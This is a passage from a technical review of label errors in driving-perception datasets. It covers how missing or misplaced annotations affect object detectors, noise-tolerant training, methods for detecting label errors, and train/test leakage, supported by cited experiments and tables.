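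With 10% of the labels missing, the score settles at 0.9. The effect on detection depends on how the missing labels are distributed. In both cases below, annotators missed 10% of all objects.

| Missing labels | Group | Unlabelled | Score | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | All objects | 10% | 0.9 | Found |
| Concentrated | One sixth of the objects | 60% | 0.4 | Missed |
| Concentrated | The other five sixths | 0% | 1.0 | Found |

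The detector finds every object in the first case and misses one in six in the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover the missed objects, but the detector would then also report every shadow and signpost that scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to reach the lowest loss, and a strictly proper loss. A loss is strictly proper if its average is lowest only when the output equals the true probability of the label. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, explain that when labels are wrong, such a loss trains the network towards the probability of the recorded label rather than the correct one. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but focal loss, which many detectors use, is not and gives scores closer to 0.5.

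Finally, there may be no visible difference between the labelled and unlabelled objects in a group. If there were one, for example if annotators skipped exactly those people who carried umbrellas, the network could learn to score those people 0 and everyone else 1.

Missed labels can push the scores of ambiguous objects below the detection threshold even when the misses are spread evenly. If blurred shapes of a certain kind are pedestrians 55% of the time and annotators miss 10% of those pedestrians, the detector's score for such shapes settles at 0.495, just below a threshold of 0.5.

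Some detectors also strengthen the effect by training mainly on the background regions with the highest object scores, which are likely to include an unlabelled pedestrian. If this selection makes each unlabelled object count three times as much as a labelled one, the score settles at 0.5 instead of 0.75 when 25% of labels are missing.

### Misplaced boxes

A detector also learns where to place a box by moving its output towards the labels. If annotators place the edge of a car a few pixels too far left as often as too far right, the errors largely cancel over many similar cars. If they always place it five pixels too far right, the detector minimises its loss by learning the same offset. The boxes that Justo Miro and colleagues found too far forward on fast cars have this second, consistent kind of error.

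Random label errors only partly cancel out. A shifted box can leave out part of the real object, and training then treats that part as background. Errors at hidden edges are also often skewed. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, one annotator may end the box at the bonnet and another may extend it to the ground, and a detector trained on both may place the edge somewhere in between.

Errors in the recording vehicle's estimated position or heading can shift all the road-layout labels taken from a map together. If the estimated heading is off by one degree, the labels for lane markings 50 metres ahead are 0.9 metres out of place. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) studies networks trained on map labels with these errors, whereas earlier work on such networks mostly disturbed the sensor data.

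### Experiments with artificial errors

The most direct way to measure the effect of label errors is to corrupt some labels at random in a well-labelled dataset, train a detector on it and test on clean labels. Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, did this with 5,985 KITTI images and a small detector, which scored an AP of 62.9 for cars when trained on the original labels.

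| Error added to the training labels | AP at 25% | AP at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes removed | 59.3 | 51.8 |
| Boxes shifted and resized | 57.7 | 50.2 |
| Random boxes added | 56.0 | 58.7 |
| All classes in an image changed | 50.6 | 38.5 |
| Boxes removed, shifted and added | 45.7 | 31.7 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the percentage refers to boxes in some rows and to whole images in others. The detector also did better with more added boxes than with fewer, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

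Removing half of the boxes lowered AP by only 11 points, partly because AP depends only on the order of the scores. If annotators miss half of all cars at random, the formula gives every car a score near 0.5, which barely changes the order. A vehicle with a fixed threshold of 0.5 could then miss about half of the cars even though the detector's AP remained fairly good. Developers who train on incomplete labels should therefore at least reset the threshold using carefully labelled data.

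Other experiments with box positions found losses of similar size. *Quantifying the effects of ground truth annotation quality on object detection* (2022) reports on the detector Mask R-CNN, trained on boxes and outlines with two kinds of artificial noise. At the highest noise level, mAP fell by 14.7 and 10.1 points on Cityscapes and by 18.5 and 11.8 on COCO. In *Narrowing the Gap* (2022), noise in the box positions lowered AP on COCO from 38.9 to 33.6 for the detector FCOS and from 37.8 to 33.7 for Faster R-CNN.

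Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Annotation quality versus quantity for object detection and instance segmentation*, compared the effects of different types of label error using three networks and parts of two datasets of general photographs. Wrong class labels did the most damage, followed by missing labels and then misplaced boxes. But in real driving data, wrong class labels are much rarer than missing labels, so they probably do less harm overall than this ranking suggests.

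Newer experiments cover more kinds of error and data but still mostly place the errors at random. *Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) combines wrong classes, misplaced boxes, missing labels and boxes around nothing, and its published code adds all four to a dataset. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) also adds errors to LiDAR data, changing 10, 20 or 50% of the labels. It acknowledges that real annotators tend to confuse similar classes, such as trucks and buses, but replaces labels with any other class at random because simulating realistic errors would require statistics on which classes people confuse.

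### Separating harm to training from a changed test

Replacing real labels with better ones avoids the artificial errors, but it usually also changes the test. A lower score after relabelling may mean that the detector got worse or that the new test contains more difficult objects. To tell which, researchers have to train one detector on each set of labels and test both detectors on both sets.

Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, made three relabelled versions of KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 frames from KITTI. In one, an annotator marked every vehicle they could identify, raising the number of boxes from 7,459 to 9,530. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022), in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, had professionals relabel five classes in about 80,000 COCO images and 5,000 images from Google's Open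 Images. Both groups tested Faster R-CNN, among other detectors.

| Trained on | Tested on | KITTI MoSeg | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Original labels | 80.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| New labels | Original labels | 78.0 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original labels | New labels | 80.9 | 30.9 | 42.6 |
| New labels | New labels | 85.3 | 32.7 | 46.5 |

The scores are mAP, but the KITTI column uses a more lenient overlap test, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

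The first and third rows show the same detector on two tests, so the score changes of +0.7, −4.3 and +3.9 points are due to the change of test. The last two rows use the same test, so they show the effect of training. Training on the new labels raised the score on those labels by 4.4, 1.8 and 3.9 points.

When Ma and colleagues replaced both the training and test labels in COCO, the score fell from 35.2 to 32.7, mostly because the test labels had changed. They concluded from the fall that their new labels lowered performance. But on the new test labels, Faster R-CNN scored higher when trained on the new training labels, particularly on people, where its score rose from 37.6 to 42.4. The new training labels lowered SSD's score on COCO by 0.6 points and YOLOv3's by 0.2. One of the three researchers works for Baobab, the annotation firm that made the new labels.

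In every column, the detector trained on the same kind of labels as those used for testing did better. Some of the apparent gain from better labels therefore comes from a closer match between the rules for the training and test labels. For KITTI MoSeg, one of the researchers drew both the new training labels and the new test labels, so a detector could gain by learning that person's habits. Testing on the original labels partly checks for this. On those labels, the transformer-based detector DETR still gained 3.9 points from the new training labels, compared with 10.9 on the new test labels, but Faster R-CNN lost 2.2.

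The new KITTI MoSeg labels also contain 40% more training boxes than the original ones. These extra boxes seem to matter more than the removal of wrong ones. Chan and colleagues made another version in which they only deleted boxes around nothing or around fully hidden vehicles. When tested on the new labels, Faster R-CNN scored 1.3 points lower and DETR 3.9 points lower after training on this version than after training on the original labels. YOLOv5 seemed to gain 2.3 points, but its results are less certain because the published table has the same three values in two rows.

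In a larger comparison, Penquitt and colleagues tested existing detectors on their new KITTI and Cityscapes labels without retraining them.

| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

The first two detectors had been trained on each dataset's original labels. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, had not been trained on KITTI's labels, and it rose from fourth to first among the six detectors tested there. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that some of its apparent false alarms were correct detections of unlabelled objects. The sharp drop in the first two detectors' performance on KITTI suggests that they may have learned which objects its annotators leave out. The results do not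 prove this, because the new test also contains many more small objects and nobody retrained the detectors on the new labels.

Chadwick and Newman found a similar gap with automatic labels. They trained a detector on 17,553 frames labelled by another detector. The trained detector scored 52.8 on a test set with labels from the same source, but 30.2 on a hand-labelled subset. Some of this difference may come from the choice of frames for the subset.

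### Whether more data makes up for poor labels

More data reduces the effect of random label errors but doesn't remove an error that all the annotators share. Suppose annotators place the edge of a box with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 pixels, and the network in effect averages over similar examples. The typical error of the average is 1 pixel with 100 examples and 0.1 pixels with 10,000. If all the annotators also place the edge 3 pixels too far right, the same increase in data reduces the typical error only from 3.2 to 3.0 pixels. Likewise, more data brings the score of the neglected sixth of objects closer to 0.4, not to 1.

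The benefit of adding more data therefore depends on whether real annotators make random or systematic errors. Kognic's *Why more training data cannot make up for poor annotations* describes an experiment on this question. Kognic sells annotation, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion in the title. The company had one group of professionals label 3,000 driving images carefully, and a second group, without training in the guidelines, label the same images. The second group drew 44,311 boxes, compared with the first group's 55,930, and left out more of the small ones. In one image, it left a whole car park beside a motorway unlabelled, which accounted for most of the 91-object difference between the two groups.

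Two detectors, one trained on each set, then labelled new images. The one trained on the careless labels found 14% fewer objects, again missing more small ones, and had also learned the second group's way of drawing boxes around partly hidden objects. Measured against careful labels, it scored 37.9 and the other detector scored 40.0.

Kognic then split each set into fifths, trained the detector on four and tested it on the other, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. A detector cannot predict random errors in the test labels, so such errors should lower its score. But the scores were almost equal, at 39.4 for the careful labels and 39.3 for the careless ones. Kognic concluded that the extra errors in the careless set were mostly systematic and that the detector had learned them.

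That conclusion is plausible, but the equal scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The careless set contained fewer small objects, which are hard to detect, so its test was probably easier, which could have hidden some additional random error. Kognic also did not increase the amount of data, so it did not directly test the claim about quantity.

Independent studies have tested the effect of the number of training images, but with random label errors. Agnew and colleagues found that adding images with worse labels still improved the networks, though by less as the labels got worse. Yang and colleagues removed either a share of the labels in every image or whole images, keeping the number of labelled objects the same in both cases. The smaller, fully labelled sets gave better detectors on both COCO and PASCAL VOC, another photo dataset. With a fixed annotation budget, it is therefore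 better to label fewer images completely.

There is also some independent evidence that detectors learn systematic errors. *3D Annotation Of Arbitrary Objects In The Wild* (2021) tested a network trained on partly automatic labels that tended to leave out small details of scooters. The scooter labels had an average IoU of 0.81 with careful hand-drawn outlines, while the network's outlines had only 0.63. For the other classes, the network did almost as well as its labels. Some of the drop may have occurred because the scooters in the test images looked different.

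So poor labels are still useful as additional data if their errors are mostly random, or if the developer later trains on better labels, as Waymo did for STELLAR. Poor labels don't help a detector learn to find the kinds of object they leave out.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

Developers can also change the training so that wrong labels have less influence. Yang and colleagues replaced the loss that treats every unlabelled region as background with a positive-unlabelled loss:

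$$R=\pi R_p^{+}+\max\{0,\;R_u^{-}-\pi R_p^{-}\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of regions that contain real objects, and $R_p^{+}$ is the average loss on labelled objects with a target of 1. $R_u^{-}$ is the average loss on unlabelled regions with a target of 0. Some of those regions contain real objects, so the method subtracts the loss they should contribute, which it estimates from the labelled objects as $\pi R_p^{-}$. The maximum keeps this difference from becoming negative. Because $\pi$ is unknown, the researchers estimated it from the detector's own output during training.

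This loss improved the detector at most levels of missing labels. It even gave a gain of 0.2 to 0.3 points with the full original labels, perhaps because those were incomplete too. But the method assumes that the labelled objects are typical of all objects. If annotators rarely label people behind parked cars, it underestimates how many of them are in the unlabelled regions.

Another approach uses a symmetric loss, whose values for all possible labels add up to a constant. One example is the absolute difference between the score $s$ and the target. If a share $m$ of labels is missing, the average loss is $(1-m)(1-s)+ms$, which is lowest at $s=1$ if fewer than half of the labels are missing and at $s=0$ if more than half are. The table shows where scores would settle with unlimited data. For the positive-unlabelled loss, it also assumes that the share of objects is known.

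| Loss | 10% missing, spread evenly | 60% missing in one sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Positive-unlabelled | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Absolute difference | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both alternatives fully correct the evenly spread errors. For the neglected sixth, the first alternative barely helps, and the second makes the problem worse because even lowering the threshold no longer recovers the objects.

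Olmin and Lindsten add that a symmetric loss does not guarantee reliable confidence scores, and they found that networks trained with one can still memorise wrong labels. When label errors replace the correct class with each of the other classes equally often, ordinary cross-entropy already preserves the most probable class. In a small example with two classes and 20% of the labels changed, accuracy on clean data fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but the network became much less certain.

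Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so wrong labels keep a high loss for longer. Co-teaching uses this by training two networks side by side, each learning only from the examples on which the other has a low loss. Chadwick and Newman adapted the method to detectors by selecting individual objects instead of whole images. It raised AP from 45.7 to 66.6 when combined errors affected a quarter of the KITTI labels, and from 31.7 to 60.5 when they affected half. On their automatically labelled data, however, it raised the score against human labels only from 30.2 to 32.7, probably because a real labeller's errors form patterns that the networks also learn early.

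Co-teaching works only if most labels of a given kind are correct. In the neglected sixth, correct labels are the exceptions, so the method may discard them. It could also discard correctly labelled wheelchair users, whose loss is high because they are rare.

Misplaced boxes can be corrected in a different way, by using one network's combined predictions to gradually improve the labels used to train another. In *Narrowing the Gap*, this raised FCOS from 33.6 to 35.6, recovering 2.0 of the 5.3 points lost. The method can reduce random scatter, but if all the boxes are shifted the same way, the predictions will be too.

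### Training on soft labels

Annotators sometimes disagree because the image is ambiguous. If six of 11 annotators call a distant figure a pedestrian and five call it a cyclist, a majority vote records "pedestrian" and drops the disagreement. A network trained on many such votes learns to assign similar figures a pedestrian probability near 100%. A soft label keeps the vote shares, 55% and 45%, as targets, and cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output matches them. The planner can then allow for the figure moving at a cyclist's speed.

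In preliminary experiments, Penquitt and colleagues found that training detectors on soft labels slightly improved how well their confidence matched their accuracy and human judgement. They think the gains were small because the loss functions were designed for single answers. Because collecting 11 answers per object is expensive, developers may want to reserve soft labels for ambiguous objects.

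Soft labels only help with objects that somebody has marked, so a pedestrian without a box still counts as background. If all 11 annotators follow the same wrong instruction, their agreement makes the wrong answer look certain. The soft labels from Penquitt and colleagues cover uncertainty about an object's class but not about the position of its box. Measuring uncertainty about position would require several independently drawn boxes for each object.

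## Finding and correcting label errors

Rechecking every label is too expensive for most driving datasets. Penquitt and colleagues paid €4.50 an hour for 5,000 hours of annotation, which covered about 27,500 images from four datasets, or about 11 minutes per image. The budget did not cover COCO's 118,000 training images. At the same rate, a million images would take about 180,000 hours. Automated methods therefore rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong, and people check only the highest-ranked ones.

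### The cost of finding one error

In label-error detection, precision is the share of flagged places that contain a real label error, and recall is the share of all label errors that the method flags. If each check takes $t$ seconds and precision is $P$, reviewers spend an average of $t/P$ seconds per error found.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labelled boxes and 1,000 label errors. A method flags 2,000 places, and 500 of them contain an error, so its precision is 25% and its recall 50%. At 20 seconds per check, the review takes 11 hours, or 80 seconds per error found, but leaves the other 500 errors in the dataset. Checking all 100,000 boxes would take 556 hours, or at least 33 minutes per error found, and would still miss pedestrians who have no box.

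Precision also depends on how common label errors are. A method that flags 90% of wrong labels and 2% of correct ones has a precision of 92% if a fifth of the labels are wrong, but only 31% if one in a hundred is.

### Loss inspection

A detector's loss is high where its output contradicts the label, so a high loss can point to a wrong label. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, applied this idea to two-stage detectors. The first stage of such a detector proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies them and adjusts their boxes. The method has four steps:

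1. Run the detector and add every labelled box to its proposals, so that each label gets a score even where the detector finds nothing.
2. Calculate each box's loss against the dataset's labels as in training, and add up the classification and position losses of both stages.
3. Where boxes overlap, keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Sort the remaining boxes by loss and review them from the top.

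If the detector gives an unlabelled pedestrian a score of 0.99, the classification loss is $-\log 0.01=4.6$. With a correct label, it would be 0.01.

To test the method, the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels in clear daytime images from BDD100K. They used equal numbers of four errors: deleting a box, shifting a box, changing its class and moving it to another image. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. Loss inspection scored 56.6 out of 100, compared with 31.1 for ranking boxes by the detector's confidence.

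They then reviewed the 200 boxes with the highest loss in the original datasets and found 34 real errors in BDD100K and 96 in KITTI. In KITTI, 75 of the 96 were boxes around nothing visible, typically because an object had passed behind something like a bus but kept its label for several frames. None was a missing object, although missing objects are KITTI's most common error.

This weakness comes partly from the first step. A correct label box around a pedestrian the detector misses also has a high loss, and many such boxes rank near the top of the list. Considering only predicted boxes that overlapped no label raised the number of label errors among the top 200 in COCO from 50 to 125, all of them unlabelled objects.

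### ObjectLab

Loss inspection needs access to a detector's internal losses. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, present a method that needs only the labels and the boxes, classes and confidence scores that any detector returns. It gives each image a quality score from 0 to 1, which combines three sub-scores:

- The score for overlooked objects is low if the detector is more than 95% confident of an object that has no matching label.
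- The score for badly placed boxes is low if a labelled box differs clearly from the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class.
- The score for swapped classes is low if a labelled box nearly coincides with a prediction of another class that has a confidence above 95%.

Each sub-score is an average over the boxes in the image that gives low-quality boxes more weight. For boxes with qualities $q_i$, it is

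$$\bar q=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{1-q_i}}{\sum_i e^{1-q_i}}$$

An image with one good box ($q=1$) and one bad one ($q=0.1$) scores 0.36. A street scene with 19 good boxes and the same bad one scores 0.90, so an error in a crowded scene may rank far down the list. The method also ignores objects that the detector is less than 95% confident about, and labelled boxes for which the detector predicts nothing.

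The only driving data in the original tests were 5,000 computer-generated street images, 22% of which contained inserted errors. Of the 100 images with the lowest scores, 88 or 89 had an error, depending on the detector. On a part of COCO where 12% of the images had real errors, the number was 43 or 49. In both tests, the method found about four times as many images with errors as random selection would have.

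### Improbable sizes, speeds and tracks

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data with Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) use recordings, which contain information that single images lack, to check whether labels are physically plausible. Their software links each object's boxes over time into a track. From existing labels, it learns how common different values of features such as volume and speed are for each class, and combines these probabilities into a score for the track. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" that moves five metres in half a second implies a speed of 10 metres per second, which almost no pedestrian reaches.

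To find missing labels, the ranking is reversed, with the most plausible tracks first. If a detector's boxes form a track with a normal size and speed but no human label, the track probably belongs to a real object. Kang and colleagues reported up to twice the precision of earlier methods, including hand-written checks and ranking by uncertainty.

Software that flags abnormal labels misses errors that look plausible. A timing error, for example, can place every box on a fast car too far forward by the same distance, yet the car's size and speed still look normal. The software can flag correct labels for unusual objects, such as a very long vehicle or a sprinting child. It also learns what is normal from labels that may contain errors.

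### Training on inserted errors

In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues trained a network to find label errors. They treated the existing labels as correct and, for each one, with a probability of 20%, deleted the object, changed its class or added a false object. They made ten differently damaged copies of the dataset this way. The network received the image, the damaged labels, the output of an ordinary perception network and a map of the differences between labels and output. It learned to mark the places where the researchers had inserted an error.

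On inserted errors in Cityscapes, which labels objects by outline instead of by box, the network had a precision of 40.2% and a recall of 95.8%. On real errors, its precision was 6.6% and its recall 70.4%. This recall is probably still an overestimate, because the 459 real errors in the test were found by reviewing the proposals of this network and one other method, which left out any errors that both had missed.

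The network did slightly better without the camera image, with a precision of 41.1% and a recall of 96.3%. It therefore seems to have learned mainly to compare the labels with the other network's output. If a pedestrian is missing from both, this comparison cannot reveal the error.

### When the detector has learned the errors

All four methods learn from labels, or use a detector that did, and those labels may contain the errors that the method is meant to find. Schubert and colleagues measured the effect with random errors. When they corrupted a fifth of the training labels as well as the labels under review, the F1 score of loss inspection on BDD100K fell from 56.6 to 36.0, not far above the 31.7 for ranking by confidence.

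Systematic errors can give correct labels a higher loss than wrong ones. If annotators leave out 60% of the people half hidden by parked cars, the detector's score for such people settles at 0.4. An unlabelled person then has a loss of $-\log 0.6=0.51$ and a correctly labelled one has a loss of $-\log 0.4=0.92$, so loss inspection flags the correct labels first. The proof that wrong labels have a higher loss holds only if, with two classes, fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

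ObjectLab uses cross-validation to keep detectors from checking labels they have memorised. The developer divides the data into five parts, trains a detector on four and uses it to check the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been checked. Each recording has to stay within one part, or the detector will have learned the same error from a neighbouring frame. Cross-validation is only a partial remedy, because all five detectors will learn a mistake that annotators made throughout the dataset.

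A detector trained on other data does not share the dataset's particular errors, but it has its own weaknesses, often on small or unusual objects. Developers can compare successive frames or different sensors to choose recordings for labelling, and these comparisons can also reveal missing labels. They are little help in finding a person whom annotators left unlabelled throughout the recording and whom the detectors for both sensors learned not to detect.

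### The test on real errors

Penquitt and colleagues found thousands of real errors by comparing their new labels with the original ones. They used these errors to test loss inspection, MetaDetect, and a version of ObjectLab adapted to rank boxes instead of images. MetaDetect trains a second model to judge whether a detector's prediction is correct, and flags predictions that seem correct but match no label. Penquitt and colleagues did not test Kang and colleagues' method or the network trained on inserted errors.

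Two simple procedures served as baselines: reviewing every prediction that matches no label, and ranking those predictions by the detector's confidence.

| Method | Cityscapes precision | Cityscapes recall | KITTI precision | KITTI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unmatched predictions | 1.5% | 99.6% | 1.8% | 100.0% |
| Ranked by confidence | 28.1% | 43.8% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Loss inspection | 18.9% | 41.5% | 21.3% | 24.8% |
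| ObjectLab, adapted | 24.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| MetaDetect | 24.1% | 33.5% | 51.2% | 15.9% |

Ranking by confidence beat the more elaborate methods on both datasets. On KITTI, collecting 11 answers about an object took 18.5 seconds on average. At that rate, finding one error takes 33 seconds of review with confidence ranking, 87 seconds with loss inspection and 17 minutes if people review every unmatched prediction. Annotators may still have to redraw the box, because a proposal counted as correct if its overlap with the error was at least 10%.

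These numbers are also favourable because the researchers chose each method's threshold to maximise its F1 score, which a developer can't do without already knowing where the errors are.

The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Loss inspection used Cascade R-CNN, trained on each dataset's own labels, while the other methods used Grounding DINO, which had not been trained on KITTI's labels. When confidence ranking also used Cascade R-CNN, its precision on KITTI fell from 56.6% to 28.2% and its recall from 62.3% to 30.5%. On Cityscapes, whose labels are more complete, the results hardly changed. Cascade R-CNN may have learned to leave out the same objects as KITTI's annotators, which would explain this pattern, but the comparison does not prove it because the two detectors also differ in design and in how many boxes they return.

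Under the stricter definition of a label error, which excludes small and ambiguous objects, the precision of confidence ranking on KITTI fell to 20.4%. MetaDetect did best, with a precision of 35.6% and a recall of 47.6%. Precision probably fell partly because proposals that pointed to small but real errors now counted as false alarms.

### Why simulated errors are easier to find

Methods for finding label errors are more precise on simulated errors than on real ones partly because there are usually more simulated errors to find. On Cityscapes, the network trained on inserted errors raised about as many false alarms in the simulated test (4,423) as in the real one (4,568). Its correct findings fell from 2,975 to 323, mainly because the simulated test contained 3,106 errors and the real one 459. If the real test had contained as many errors as the simulated one, with the same recall and number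 of false alarms, the network's precision would have been about 32% instead of 6.6%.

Simulations also contain a different mix of error types from real data. Schubert and colleagues inserted four types in equal numbers, including boxes around nothing, which loss inspection finds well. In the real test, missing objects made up about two thirds of the errors in Cityscapes and three quarters in KITTI. Boxes around nothing did not count as errors, so some correct findings of loss inspection may have counted as false alarms.

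Randomly deleted labels are easier to find than the labels human annotators miss. Random deletion affects clearly visible cars as often as blurred ones, and a detector easily finds the clearly visible ones. Annotators mostly miss small, hidden and crowded objects, which detectors also find difficult. For Cityscapes, the inserted errors covered only objects between 800 and 10,000 pixels in area, so the network was not trained on errors involving smaller objects. Detectors can also learn annotators' systematic omissions, but not random deletions, which follow no pattern.

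### From a suspicious label to a corrected one

A person still has to decide whether a flagged label is wrong. Penquitt and colleagues, in their 2025 framework for correcting KITTI's pedestrian labels, used a detection method to propose boxes and then asked several annotators short questions about each one. The table compares the average working time per box with the time for drawing a new box.

| Task | Answers per box | Time per box |
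|---|---|---|
| Draw a box directly | – | 44 s |
| Ask whether the object is a pedestrian | 11 | 38 s |
| Ask whether it is human, then what it is doing | 22 | 57 s |
| The same, with extra answers for disputed boxes | 33 | 78 s |

A newly drawn box also needs these questions answered, so starting from a detector's proposal saves the time spent drawing. The researchers report that the framework can correct hundreds of errors in less time than annotators would need to draw the boxes. But the detection methods still missed up to 66% of the errors, and reviewers can't recover an object that is missing from the proposals.

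Several people should check each label flagged as a possible error, because careless review can make the labels worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 flagged labels are actually wrong and that a single reviewer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. On average, the reviewer corrects 45 errors but adds 95 by changing labels that were right. If 11 people review each label independently with the same error rate, the majority is wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

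### When to keep the disagreement

If six of 11 annotators call an object a pedestrian, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would do so is 28% to 79%. If 24 of 44 do, the interval narrows to 40% to 68%. The 2026 study therefore collected more answers for ambiguous objects, in some cases up to 44. On KITTI, this raised the average time per object from 18 to 101 seconds, so it makes sense only for disputed cases.

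If the additional answers resolve the disagreement, a single class is enough. If annotators still disagree because the object is too distant or blurred, a soft label records the ambiguity in the image, and developers can use it in training or leave the object out of the test score. If they disagree about whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, developers should clarify the labeling rule and ask again, because a soft label would preserve the confusion about the rule.

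A strict probability cut-off also removes real objects. When experts checked a sample from KITTI, the objects whose class they judged clearly correct had an average soft-label probability of only 74%. A developer who kept only labels above 80% would remove many of them.

### Does correction improve the detector?

Penquitt and colleagues tested existing detectors and, in a separate experiment, retrained three detectors on their new labels. The table shows how many points of average precision each retrained detector gained or lost compared with training on the original labels.

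| Detector | Cityscapes, original test labels | Cityscapes, new test labels | KITTI, original test labels | KITTI, new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +0.7 | +1.5 | −36.3 | +28.6 |
| RT-DETR-L | −0.1 | +1.1 | −44.0 | +34.1 |
| YOLOv8-L | −0.5 | +0.4 | −43.4 | +27.5 |

On Cityscapes, the gains are small enough that random variation between training runs could account for some of them. On KITTI, each detector did far better when the test labels matched its training labels. The same designs scored much higher on the new test labels once their training included small objects, so the size of those objects alone did not cause the earlier poor scores. But the two sets of labels follow different rules, so the results do not show how much better the retrained detectors would be in traffic. The researchers note that an independent assessment would need a third set of labels or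 a different task.

These gains also came from re-annotating whole datasets or, for Cityscapes, searching every training image for missing objects, not from correcting the labels that an automated method had flagged. The studies that introduced loss inspection, ObjectLab and the network trained on inserted errors measured how many errors each method found, but did not correct those errors in driving data and retrain a detector. There is therefore little evidence of what a developer gains from correcting only the flagged labels, which takes less work.

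Correcting many labels may improve a detector only slightly if the errors were found by ranking its detections by confidence. This method finds unlabelled pedestrians whom the detector already recognises, and labelling them improves it less than labelling the ones it misses. In test data, it also favours the detector that made the proposals. Its supposed false alarms become correct detections, while the pedestrians it overlooked remain unlabelled and do not count against it. Developers can avoid this bias by having people search a random sample of test images in full, without seeing any detector's output. They can also use the sample to estimate how many errors the automated method missed.

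## Overlap between training and test data

Even a perfectly labelled test set gives a misleading score if the network was trained on very similar scenes. This leakage hides failures rather than causing them, because a network that has memorised the test scenes can score as well as one that recognises new ones.

Information from the test data can reach a network in several ways:

- Near-identical frames from one drive end up in both sets.
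- Developers keep choosing between versions by their scores on the same test set.
- Separate drives for training and testing pass through the same place.

### Near-identical frames from one drive

In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), Babu, Pandey and colleagues measured how much leaked frames raise a score by copying test images into the training set. They used Cirrus, a dataset from the Silicon Valley area, with five recordings for training (4,495 images) and two for testing (1,790 images). At each step they replaced randomly chosen training images with copies of test images, retrained the detector YOLOv7 and tested it on the same test set. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

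| Share of test images copied into training | mAP |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 |
| 10% | 59.5 |
| 20% | 70.1 |
| 50% | 76.0 |
| 100% | 83.5 |

The first 179 copies made up 4% of the training set but raised the score by 10.9 points. Real leakage mostly involves similar frames rather than exact copies. The steep rise at the start suggests that similar frames matter too, since many of the remaining frames in a recording have a close neighbour in a random tenth of it.

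Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten specialists at a car maker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026). All six who prepared data or trained networks had encountered leakage, mostly because of how the data was split. One had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation, which puts neighbouring frames in both sets. Another suspected leakage when a network did unexpectedly well on scenes for which it had little training data.

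The specialists who had seen leakage in industry said their teams caught it in pilot projects, long before production. This is weak reassurance, because they could report only the leaks they knew about.

### Repeated tuning against one test set

A test set also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a detector. Suppose that 100 versions all miss 10% of pedestrians in the long run, and a developer tests each one on the same 400 pedestrians. If the versions make their errors independently, the luckiest one will miss only about 6% of the 400. If the developer picks that version and reports its test score, the score will overstate how good it is, even though no test images were in the training set. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

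Dividing the data again for each experiment can let test data overlap with training data. One verification engineer told Babu and colleagues that constant re-splitting had caused such leakage and left no valid test data. Research on public datasets has a related weakness when it reports results on the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings. *DAMap* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in reporting its nuScenes results this way.

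### Different drives through the same place

Each scene in nuScenes belongs to only one set, but the cars drove through many of the same streets repeatedly. This may matter little for detecting vehicles and pedestrians, since most of them are different on the next drive, but the road layout stays the same.

In online mapping, a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the vehicle from its current sensor data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, found that more than 84% of locations in nuScenes overlapped between the training and validation sets, as did 54% in Argoverse 2. A network could therefore score well by memorising the map of each place. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 85.5% of the nuScenes test samples lay within five metres of a training sample.

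Both groups then trained and tested mapping networks on splits that keep the places apart.

| Network | Dataset | Study | mAP, original split | mAP, separate places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamMapNet | nuScenes | Yuan and colleagues | 62.9 | 33.9 |
| MapTR | nuScenes | Yuan and colleagues | 48.7 | 20.9 |
| MapTRv2 | nuScenes | Lilja and colleagues | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| MapTRv2 | Argoverse 2 | Lilja and colleagues | 65.3 | 55.2 |

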